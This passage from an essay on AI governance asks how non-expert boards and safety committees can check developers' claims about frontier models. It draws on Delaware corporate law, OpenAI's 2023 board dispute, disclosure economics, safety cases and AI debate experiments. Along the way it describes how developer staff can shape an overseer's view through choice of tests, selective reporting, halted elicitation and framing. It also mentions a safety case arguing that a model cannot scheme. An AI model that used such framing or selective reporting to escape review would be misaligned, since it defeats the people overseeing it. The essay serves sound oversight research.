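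The court criticised the directors for "blind" reliance, not for their lack of financial expertise. None of them was an investment banker or a financial analyst, and the court did not require an outside valuation. It also accepted that insiders are often better placed to gather information. But nobody had asked where the $55 came from. Any director could have asked this without financial training, and the answer would have revealed the problem. An AI overseer can likewise ask how a team arrived at a score, even if it needs help understanding the reply.

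Delaware judges also expect a board to have some system for learning about its company's most serious risks. In a 2021 case that followed the 2018 and 2019 crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, the court allowed a shareholder lawsuit against Boeing's directors to proceed but did not decide whether they were liable. According to Weinstein, Epstein and Lucas (2021), no board committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety, and employees' safety complaints had no route to the board. After the first crash, managers blamed the crew and told directors they did not need to attend the briefing. The court concluded that the board had passively accepted management's view that the aircraft was safe (Mondaq, 2021).

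Boeing settled, and agreed to create a safety committee and have at least three directors with relevant expertise. Then in January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew off one of its jets at 15,000 feet. Shareholders sued again, and in August 2026 Zurn dismissed the case, finding that the board had been attentive to safety (*In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, 2026). Its committee of independent directors with technical or safety expertise had met at least 23 times in about two and a half years, and management had reported to the board at length. Much of that reporting had nothing to do with the causes of the blowout. A board can therefore have expert members, receive regular reports and meet its legal duty without hearing about the fault that leads to an accident.

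Someone who has to rely on a company can also attach conditions. The California Attorney General relied solely on OpenAI's own account of its restructuring, but he made his agreement depend on the company having left out no material facts, and he reserved all his legal rights. An overseer could similarly require a developer's staff to declare that a safety report omits no important result. This would discourage deliberate omissions but not prevent honest mistakes, and someone would still have to discover an omission before the condition could be enforced.

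### Knowledge and conflicts of interest

The best reason to defer to a developer is that its researchers know the model better than anyone else. They have seen earlier versions fail, they know what data went into training, and they may have worked with the model for months. An overseer who overrules them without comparable knowledge may well replace a good judgement with a bad one. The developer also has an incentive to avoid a disaster, which could bring lawsuits and new regulation. On this view, an overseer should make sure that capable people did the work and then accept their conclusion.

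But knowing a model well does not remove a conflict of interest. Suppose an overseer thinks, before any testing, that a model has a 20% chance of being above a dangerous threshold. The developer's staff correctly report a safe model as below the threshold 95% of the time. If they have no stake in the answer, they also wrongly report a dangerous model as below it 10% of the time. When they report "below", the model then still has a 2.6% chance of being dangerous.

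Now suppose that pressure to launch leads the staff to stop testing early or give the model the benefit of the doubt, and they miss a dangerous model 40% of the time. After the same report, the chance that the model is dangerous is 9.5%. If releasing a dangerous model would do 20 times as much harm as releasing a safe one would do good, the overseer should approve the release in the first case and refuse it in the second. The staff know the model equally well in both cases, and nobody has to lie. Since the two reports would look the same, the overseer needs another way to learn how hard the staff tried to find a danger.

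Delaware's rules on conflicts of interest do little about this problem, because the law generally counts a benefit as a conflict only if other shareholders don't share it. All shareholders share the profit from releasing a model, so a director's ordinary interest in that profit would not normally count. The Court of Chancery has, however, denied the protection of section 141(e) to directors who stood to gain personally from a decision. In one case Uebler describes, a director had voted for bonuses for himself and his colleagues on the advice of pay consultants, and the court made him return all $3 million of his. Uebler thinks courts should protect even directors like these if they relied on the advice honestly and reasonably.

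The developer's interest affects some claims more than others. A company whose model weights are stolen loses one of its most valuable assets, so it has good reason to look hard for weaknesses in its security. An overseer can reasonably defer to the company's engineers about which weakness to fix first. The overseer has less reason to defer about how much to spend on keeping out a foreign government, because much of the harm from a theft by that government would fall on people outside the company.

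Deference is also less risky when the developer can undo a mistake. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that it has published. The overseer should therefore be most reluctant to defer when a company is about to publish a model's weights and its staff report that the model is below a threshold, because the launch can go ahead on time only if they report that.

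## How developers' framing shapes what overseers conclude

A developer can shape an overseer's conclusion without lying. It frames the evidence by choosing which tests to run, which results to report, and which words and comparisons to use in describing them. Framing isn't misconduct in itself, since someone has to make these choices and the developer's staff often know best which tests are worth running. The danger is that an overseer will treat the developer's account as though it covered everything that matters.

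### Choosing the test

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research ability, because the model had done too well on most of the automated tests for them to settle the question. In the system card, the document where a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks, the company reported that none of the 16 respondents thought better tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months.

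Those 16 people knew the model well, and a survey may have been the best evidence available at the time. But the sample was small, everyone in it worked for the company, and the company wrote the question. An overseer might have preferred a trial that tested the model on a junior researcher's real assignments for several weeks, but a trustee who had never seen such an assignment would have found it hard to propose that trial.

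A developer can gain a lot by choosing the test, even if it must report the result honestly. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) shows this with a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a case and a judge who knows exactly how he did it. Their numbers apply equally well to a release decision.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 models are safe, and that the overseer approves a model if it is at least as likely to be safe as unsafe. The developer wants all of them approved. With no test, the overseer rejects every model, because each is probably unsafe. With a perfect test, it approves the 30 safe ones. The developer does best with a test that passes every safe model and 3/7 of the unsafe ones, so that 30 safe and 30 unsafe models pass. A model that passes then has a 50% chance of being safe, which is just enough for approval, so the overseer approves all 60.

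An expert overseer knows that a pass means only 50% and knows why the developer picked this test, but will still approve the 60. The developer has no reason to supply better evidence than the overseer's standard requires.

A naive overseer, who takes a pass as proof of safety, would approve the same 60 models but be more confident that they are safe, and might see no need to watch them closely after release. A developer who knew the overseer was naive could also win approval with a much worse test, one that every model passes.

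| Test and overseer | Models approved (of 100) | Unsafe models approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test, expert overseer | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Developer's best test, expert overseer | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Test that every model passes, naive overseer | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Perfect test, either overseer | 30 | 0 | 100 |

Expertise therefore protects the overseer from the worst outcome. But with the developer's test, an expert overseer makes 70 correct decisions, the same number it would make by refusing every model without a test. To do better, it needs some say in which test is used. If it could insist on one that passed every safe model and only a tenth of the unsafe ones, it would approve 37 models, seven of them unsafe, and make 93 correct decisions.

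The overseer can also get a better test by setting a stricter standard. If it approves only models that are at least 90% likely to be safe, the developer needs a test that passes at most one in 21 unsafe models. Approvals then fall to about 33, of which about three are unsafe. This works only if the overseer can tell whether a test is that good and keeps to its standard when a launch is waiting.

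The overseer's default decision when there is no evidence also matters. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader gains nothing by providing information if the other side would already do what he wants. If 60 of every 100 models were safe, this overseer would approve all of them untested, and an informative test could only reduce the number of approvals. A committee that approves any model not shown to be dangerous therefore gives a developer little reason to look hard for danger.

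Real overseers are usually in a weaker position than the judge in the example. Nobody knows exactly what share of dangerous models would pass a given evaluation, since that depends partly on elicitation, and an overseer may not know how the staff did the elicitation. The example also assumes that the prosecutor can't hide a result. Suppose instead that whenever a model fails, the staff adjust the test, rerun it once and report only the pass. If the two attempts are independent, about 67% of unsafe models will pass at least one, and a model with a reported pass has only a 39% chance of being safe. An overseer that doesn't know about the second attempt will still put that chance at 50%, and will approve models it would otherwise refuse.

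### Choosing what to report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short model card, its version of a system card, about three weeks later. The card contained no results from the dangerous-capability tests in Google's safety framework. Readers couldn't tell whether Google had skipped the tests, had run them and found nothing, or had found something. In a fuller report later that year, Google disclosed that the model had reached an "alert threshold" for help with cyber attacks, which the company sets below the critical level to give early warning.

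In theory, this kind of silence shouldn't help a company. The economist Sanford Grossman explained why in a 1981 paper about sellers who know how good their products are. Suppose each developer has a safety score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely and higher scores safer. A developer can withhold its score but can't falsify it. If the overseer assumed that a silent developer had an average score of 50, every developer with more than 50 would publish. The remaining silent developers would then average 25, so those with more than 25 would publish as well. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with the worst possible score has nothing to gain by publishing, so the overseer can infer that a silent developer has that score.

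In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined the common belief that competition among interested parties brings out the truth. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about both the subject and the parties' interests. If the decision maker lacks that sophistication or knowledge, competition is not generally enough, although it helps more when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. An overseer that hears only from the developer lacks even that help, so it needs its own knowledge and scepticism.

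Much of the knowledge an overseer needs is about what evidence should exist. For example, if a developer's report omits scores at larger computing budgets, an experienced tester can ask for them and treat a refusal as a bad sign. An overseer without that experience may not notice the omission.

A developer can more easily hide a result when overseers are unsure whether it exists. *Disclosure models* (Jiang, 2025), a set of lecture notes on corporate reporting, explains that investors give a silent manager some benefit of the doubt because he may have nothing to disclose. Managers with sufficiently bad news can therefore withhold it, even though investors are sceptical of silence.

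We can calculate the size of this effect for the safety scores if we assume that a developer who never ran the test can't prove it, and that the overseer makes its best estimate of the score when the developer reports nothing. If the overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer ran the test, a developer does best to hide any score below about 41. The cut-off falls to about 24 if the overseer is 90% sure, and to about 9 if it is 99% sure. The overseer can therefore force more disclosure by becoming more certain that the test was run, even if it knows nothing about the result.

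A list of required tests can give an overseer without technical training some of this certainty. If a safety framework lists ten evaluations and the report covers nine, anyone can see that one is missing. But tests go out of date quickly, so a developer has good reason not to commit to a fixed list. Anthropic has no such list for its automated-research threshold, which makes it harder for the trustees to notice an omission.

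A company may reasonably leave some information out of a public document. For example, a detailed account of a biology evaluation could help someone build a weapon. But that doesn't justify withholding the account from a committee whose members have promised confidentiality, so a member who is given this explanation can ask for the full version.

People tend to be less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory game, described in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player knew a number and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and the other player had to guess it. When the first player said nothing, the second guessed too high on average. Guessers did better when they learned the true number after each round. An overseer rarely gets such feedback, because a model it approved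 by mistake may not cause visible harm for a long time, if ever.

### Choosing the words and comparisons

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which people tried to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. In the system card, Anthropic expressed the difference as an "uplift" of 2.53 times.

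The company could have described the same result as a gain of 38 percentage points, or said that the model roughly halved the marks participants lost. It could also have compared the model with an older one instead of with the internet alone, which would probably have made the increase look smaller. Someone who saw only the ratio also wouldn't know that the largest possible uplift was four times, because the internet-only group scored 25% and a perfect plan would score 100%.

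Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and it did not use the ratio to play down the danger. Still, an overseer who wants to judge such a decision independently should ask for the two scores as well as the ratio.

Arguments about marginal risk also depend on a choice of comparison. A new model seems to add less danger when other companies' models are more dangerous, even though it is no safer. An overseer can ask how dangerous the model looks without that comparison and doesn't need to understand neural networks to do so, and restating a percentage is even easier. Choosing the right comparison takes more knowledge, such as a virologist's sense of what a plan that scores 63% would achieve in a laboratory.

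Wording can sway experts even in their own field. In 1982, the physician Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked doctors to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. 84% chose surgery when they saw survival rates, but only 50% did when they saw the same results as death rates. A committee of machine-learning researchers might likewise think better of a safeguard that "blocks 99% of attacks" than of the same safeguard when told it "lets one attack in 100 through". The committee could guard against this by asking to see important results stated both ways.

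### OpenAI's board in 2022 and 2023

In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had six members. Three were insiders: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. On 17 November the board fired Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it and that this had hindered its work.

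Nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. The directors had complained about the information they had, but according to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), the employees' letter said the directors lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI. Altman was back within five days, and only one of the four directors who had removed him, D'Angelo, stayed on the board.

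Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). The directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She said Altman also gave them inaccurate information on several occasions about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" for them to know how well the processes worked or what needed to change (transcript in Metacast, *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*).

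Toner told the interviewer that the board took so long to act because Altman had an innocuous-sounding explanation for every incident. The directors had few other accounts to compare with his. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* quotes her from the same interview calling the chief executive the board's main source of information about the company.

The best-known dispute concerns a safety board that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft to review new models before release. According to a 2025 account by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one.

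She could do this without technical training because she knew that an approval should leave a record and was sceptical enough to ask for it. The episode fits the theory of disclosure well, because a reader who knows what evidence should exist can check a claim she couldn't assess on technical grounds.

A second incident from about the same time shows the limits of this method. Microsoft began testing an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors about the breach. Toner could ask for proof of the three approvals because Altman had mentioned them, but the directors had no reason to ask about India because nobody had mentioned it. The test later became one of the red flags that led to Altman's firing, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, a report on the trial at which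 several of those involved testified in 2026.

Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, had sued Altman, Brockman, the company and Microsoft, alleging that they had betrayed OpenAI's nonprofit mission. McCauley testified that she had worried Altman was not forthcoming enough with the board for its unusual structure to work. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no, Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*.

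Murati knew far more about OpenAI's models than most overseers will, but her expertise did not help her judge a statement about what the lawyers had said. She checked it by asking Jason Kwon, who had been the company's general counsel. A director could have asked him too, but only after learning that someone was proposing to skip the review.

### OpenAI's side of the story

OpenAI's later board disputed much of this. Stokel-Walker notes that an outside law firm, WilmerHale, reviewed the firing and found that a breakdown in trust had caused it, not concerns about AI safety. OpenAI said in its March 2024 summary that the earlier board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The company didn't publish the full report, so outsiders know the findings mainly through OpenAI's own account.

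The review's main finding is consistent with Toner's account. In the Clearer Thinking interview *AI, US-China relations, and lessons from the OpenAI board* (2025), she too rejected the idea that the board acted out of fear of the technology or in a fight between safety and progress. Directors can lose trust in a chief executive because he misinforms them about safety procedures, even if they don't think any particular product is dangerous.

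Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, answered Toner and McCauley in the *Economist* in May 2024. They wrote that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in six months of close contact with the company, and that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. The launch the directors missed can therefore be accurately described either as the debut of the fastest-growing consumer product up to that time or as a new way of using an old model. The choice of description affects whether Altman's silence looks like concealment or like a chief executive not bothering the board with something minor. In November 2022, nobody knew how popular ChatGPT would become.

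The trial didn't settle whether Altman had misled his directors. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but those claims were about the company's charitable mission. Toner and McCauley also had an interest in defending a decision that had cost them their board seats, and Musk's lawyers, who represented the owner of a rival AI company, wanted Altman to look dishonest. Murati's evidence is harder to dismiss as a grievance, because she signed the letter calling for Altman's return.

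### Did the board lack expertise or information?

The directors lacked information about the approvals, the test in India and the launch of ChatGPT. A professor of machine learning in Toner's position would have known no more than she did about what Microsoft was doing in India.

Nathan Labenz, a technology entrepreneur, joined the OpenAI red team that tried to find dangerous behaviour in GPT-4 before its release. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, he recalls that the team had only about 30 members, that half of them were not engaged, and that most had little skill at prompting. He took his concerns to a director, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it.

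Toner remembers such a demonstration in the summer of 2022, about nine months before the release, and found it mind-blowing. The developer picks the tasks in a demonstration, so it reveals little about what a model will do for someone with bad intentions. A director who had run evaluations would probably have asked to use the model, and wanted to know who was on the red team and how long they had spent on it. The independent directors do seem to have lacked expertise on this point.

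More expertise would not have given the board a reliable test, and even a fully informed board would have had to judge results from rough methods. In her evidence for the trial, Toner compared making AI models to alchemy rather than chemistry, meaning that there was no clear-cut way to test them for safety. Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom that Toner described the joint safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

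Sutskever's presence on the board makes it harder to explain the case mainly by a lack of expertise. He was one of the world's leading machine-learning researchers, and as chief scientist he could have assessed any evaluation OpenAI ran. But he worked for Altman, which made it difficult to challenge him in the boardroom. Sutskever testified that he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the firing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In an earlier deposition, he said he had been waiting until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman.

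When Sutskever did act, he sent the independent directors a long memo about Altman's conduct, based largely on screenshots from Murati. His scientific training had little to do with the case he made. Until then, the independent directors had lacked much of what the staff knew, and Sutskever, who had the expertise, had not been independent enough to speak.

Other employees also kept quiet. Toner recalled in the Clearer Thinking interview that many people had criticisms of a powerful person but were afraid to voice them while they expected him to stay in power.

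## How a non-expert can judge an expert's claim

A director who can't assess a test may still be able to assess the people who ran it. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, when she has no opinion on the subject that she trusts and can't become an expert before she has to decide. Goldman thought Hardwig was too pessimistic in describing a layperson's reliance on experts as blind, because someone who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion can still have grounds for thinking one expert's reasons are better than another's.

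He looked for those grounds in five places: the arguments the experts exchange, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. To see how an overseer could use these, suppose a director receives a recommendation to release a model. The developer's staff have concluded that the model's hacking ability is below a set threshold, and an outside tester disagrees.

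### What the director can learn about the experts

Much of the dispute will consist of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which only experts can check. For most directors, one example is the claim that the testers' prompts brought out the model's full ability. But anyone can check whether the report includes a test with a larger computing budget.

The director can also watch the tester and the developer's staff argue. If the tester answers every point the staff make and they never answer hers, she probably knows more about the question. Goldman thinks a novice can reasonably draw this inference, but he warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign of knowledge because skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too. A developer's staff may answer smoothly because they have had more practice at briefing boards. The director also can't compare the two sides this way if she never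 hears from the tester.

Counting the endorsements of five more people at the company could mislead her. In the earlier example, a model had a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a report of "below the threshold" from staff with no stake in the answer reduced that to 2.6%. If a second team has the same error rates, makes its mistakes independently and also reports "below", the chance falls to about 0.3%. If the second team just accepts the first team's word, the chance stays at 2.6%, and adding more such teams doesn't change it. Goldman shows that a team that follows the first only 80% of the time also makes no difference if it is equally likely to follow whether the first team is right or wrong.

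Experts who share an employer or training usually fall between these extremes. Two teams that learned the same prompting methods tend to miss the same abilities, even if neither copies the other. A second expert's agreement adds evidence if she ran a different test or checked the first team's reasoning for flaws it had missed. So the director should ask her what she did to check the claim.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent experts is not true in general. One possible exception is a professor who runs no tests but endorses only developers whose past reports have held up. For a non-expert, her endorsement is some evidence of the developer's reliability.

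Third-party appraisals, including credentials, have a similar weakness. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, since an institution certifies people who have mastered the methods and beliefs it considers basic. If the whole field underestimates how much elicitation matters, a doctorate in it won't protect anyone from that mistake.

Interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. This doesn't prove that the companies' researchers were biased, because companies may have chosen to fund studies of more promising drugs. Still, a director has reason to give a developer's claim of "below the threshold" less weight than a claim of "above the threshold", which would go against the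 developer's commercial interest. The outside tester may also want publicity or more work from the developer. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is much harder for a novice to notice.

Goldman suggests that track records may be the best evidence. In 2001, only an expert could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice can therefore recognise an expert by checking her earlier predictions. A director could check whether the staff's last safeguards worked as well as the staff had forecast. Goldman points out that a juror has no chance to research a witness's record, but directors serve for years, so they can build up a record of the staff's forecasts. Track records are less useful for the most serious risks, where a mistaken approval may never come to light.

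All five sources concern the experts, not the model. The alternative is to assess the issue oneself. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls this extremely unpromising because experts' training gives them a large advantage, and it doubts that non-experts can reliably reach a better-justified judgement. But an overseer can assess the issue in parts by asking the developer to break its argument into steps, some of which she may be able to follow.

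### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, and Britain now requires safety cases for many new defence, nuclear and rail systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also lists healthcare, cars and high-rise buildings among the fields that have adopted them. The writer of a safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this model is safe to release to the public", and divides it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence that a reader can inspect.

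Suppose a developer wants to show that a model can't carry out a long attack on a company's network. One step of the case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | An attacker using this model would complete the simulated attack in fewer than 1% of attempts. |
| Evidence | The testers made 300 independent attempts, and all of them failed. |
| Link | If the true rate were 1%, 300 failures in a row would happen only about 5% of the time. |
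| Rebuttal | The testers stopped each attempt at 10 million tokens, but an attacker could afford 100 million. |

The rebuttal gives a reason to doubt that the 300 failures are evidence about an attacker with more money, without disputing the failures themselves or the arithmetic. Safety engineers call such a reason a defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes "undercutting" defeaters like this one, which cast doubt on a claim, from "rebutting" defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite. If an outside tester had completed the attack in five of 100 attempts, that would be a rebutting defeater.

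The developer could repeat the test with 100 million tokens, limit the claim to attackers with small budgets, or leave the question open and argue that the remaining doubt is acceptable. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a method in which a case is incomplete until the developer has either dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. A director without technical training can check whether every objection has an answer. She may need help to judge whether the answer is good, and somebody has to think of the objection first.

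Finding objections to an expert's claim takes time. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that a model was incapable of scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers don't want. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how an outside team examined it. The reviewers studied safety-case methods, read the case separately and listed their concerns. Then they checked its logic, built a model of the system it described, and split up to weigh the evidence and search for counterclaims. A director who gets the papers the evening before a vote doesn't have time to do this, however clearly the developer wrote them.

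### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks safety cases encourage confirmation bias. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises the problem: people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and ignore evidence that it isn't. Leveson prefers to make developers follow a prescribed process. She argued in a mailing-list discussion (*NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, 2014) that this avoids the bias because the developer doesn't choose what to tell the regulator. For frontier AI, the equivalent would be to require developers to run a fixed list of tests and report every result.

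One reply is that a good safety case must also examine why a system might be unsafe. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for a stricter kind of safety case, calls for a documented search for defeaters, which are reasons the case might be wrong. It also describes a "countercase", a full argument for the opposite of the main claim. Its proposals are meant to counter confirmation bias throughout a project, because outside reviewers are a good defence but mostly arrive near the end.

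Another reply is that other approaches may be just as vulnerable. In the same discussion, Peter Ladkin (2014) asked why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from it. A contributor to a later thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew companies that presented the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and saw no sign of systematic bias among safety-case assessors. These are experienced people's impressions, and neither message includes a measurement.

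In *Safety Cases* (2020), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who research the method themselves, reject some of the criticism, such as the idea that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of a project, but consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. They found little evidence that safety cases improve safety, since most of what exists comes from interviews and accounts of individual projects. They add that the same is true of most safety activities, because the effects are so hard to measure. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), Hobbs is more pessimistic, citing earlier research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case untainted by this bias.

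An overseer should treat a safety case as a list of things to question. The danger is what MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* calls a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to achieve it. The inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft also found this fault.

AI tools make this danger worse because they can produce a coherent safety case that nobody at the company fully understands. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that the decision-maker also write a statement of what she understands. For each part of the case, she records either that she could explain and defend it herself or that she is trusting someone else, and why that trust is justified. She also lists what she doesn't understand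 and notes whether her decision depends on it.

In the hacking example, a director who doesn't know how the simulated network works could reasonably leave that to a security specialist if only the result matters. But if her vote depends on whether 10 million tokens is a realistic limit, and she doesn't know, she has to find out, justify relying on someone else, or refuse to decide. Barrett and colleagues worked through the method for a fictional robotics company but have not yet tried its tests of understanding on real decision-makers.

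### Experiments with two debaters

An overseer may also spot a weak argument more easily if someone knowledgeable argues the other side. AI researchers have tested this because they hope debates between AI models will help people supervise models that know more than their supervisors. The judges in these experiments are in a similar position to a director without technical training.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about science-fiction stories that only the AI models could read. In the debates, two copies of a model argued for different answers over three rounds. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, one model argued for a single answer, which was right half the time. A tool marked which quotations came from the story.

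People chose the right answer 60% of the time without help, 78% with one adviser, and 88% with two debaters. In further tests, AI judges became less accurate when a lone adviser was made more persuasive, but more accurate when both debaters were.

The human judges had lacked only information, and they could trust the marked quotations. Later experiments used harder topics. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about the disease. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, with a single adviser.

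*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics. About half started with a false general belief about their topic.

| Study | Before help, or without it | After one adviser | After two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
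| Rahman and colleagues | 61% (adviser), 63% (debate) | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51% (adviser), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

In all three studies, non-experts judged more accurately after hearing two debaters than after hearing one adviser, but they still weren't reliable. In the most recent study, participants who heard a debate were right only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

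Debate has also failed in some tests. Carro and colleagues note that in earlier work, short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. When they used AI models as judges, accuracy rose from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 72% to 48% for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI model propose a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, let a second criticise it, and had a weaker model judge whether the solution was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to treat the criticism as one more opinion instead of checking it. A director who hears a dissenting expert could easily do the same.

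### When only one side presents

A boardroom usually resembles the one-adviser condition. The developer's staff make a recommendation, and nobody of equal knowledge has the job of opposing it. Directors often have no tool to verify the staff's quotations from the evidence. They can ask questions, but Khan and colleagues found that letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy. When judges had only one adviser, their most common mistake was failing to get the key passages from an adviser who was defending the wrong answer.

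Rahman and colleagues' figures give an estimate of how much depends on the adviser being right. Judges' accuracy rose from about 62% to 84% when the lone adviser argued for the truth, and fell from about 61% to 37% when he argued for a falsehood. About half of the judges who were initially right changed their minds after a mistaken adviser contradicted them.

A developer's staff are presumably right more than half the time. If the judges responded in the same way to an adviser who was right in more than about 70% of cases, they would be more accurate on average than they were after a debate. So a board with competent and honest staff may do well most of the time by listening to them. But if the adviser was right 90% of the time, the judges would still go wrong in 63% of the cases where he was mistaken, and probably in more of them in practice, since people trust an adviser with a good record.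 In release decisions, those few cases could include the dangerous models, so the overseer needs a way to hear the other side before the vote.

### Dissents, private questions and recorded forecasts

A committee can require every release recommendation to come with a written dissent by someone who knows the tests. Some indirect support for this comes from Elasky and colleagues, who found that a single independent critique produced most of the benefit of a debate and that further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. A written dissent might therefore work about as well as a live debate. But their judges were AI models working on problems with checkable answers, and directors may behave differently.

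A weak dissent could do harm, because if managers pick a junior employee to write it and then answer every point, they will look like the better experts by Goldman's test. The committee should therefore choose the author and have someone check at least one factual claim in the dissent. If nobody at the company disagrees, the committee can ask for the strongest case against release. Barrett and colleagues suggest asking whether a safety case represents dissenting experts' views or glosses over them.

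Talking to staff privately can reveal criticisms they won't put in writing, like those OpenAI's employees had of Altman before his firing. It is best to speak to people separately, before they have settled on a common answer, because their agreement is then stronger evidence. A generalist can ask each person which result surprised them most, what they would test with another month, and who disagreed with the conclusion.

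Private answers can also be unreliable. Staff may own shares in the company, hold a grudge or fear that a director will repeat what they say. If management chooses whom the director meets, she may hear the official account several times. A private complaint is most useful when it leads to something she can verify, such as a test record missing from the report.

Where experts have no track record, recording their forecasts can create one. Before an evaluation, the staff write down how likely the model is to exceed a given score, and the committee writes down what it would do if that happened. Suppose the staff give a 10% chance of a dangerous result on each of ten independent tests, and three of the tests produce one. If the forecasts were sound, three or more dangerous results would occur only about 7% of the time. This gives the committee a reason to question the next forecast, though it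 doesn't prove the staff were overconfident. The committee's written plan also makes it harder for anyone to decide afterwards that a bad score doesn't matter.

However, the people making the forecasts often control the tests. A team that expects a model to score low may stop trying to raise the score once it gets a low one, and its forecast will then look accurate because the team did too little to bring out what the model can do. Someone else should run at least some of the tests used to check the forecasts.

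Committee members can write down their own judgements too. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, combining people's separate votes after a debate and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy from 46% to 65%, whereas discussing the debate in a group did not improve accuracy. When the researchers forced panels of identical AI judges to reach a consensus, accuracy fell. If committee members vote privately before discussion, there is at least a record of who had doubts and later dropped them.

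## Technical experts as members and staff of boards and trusts

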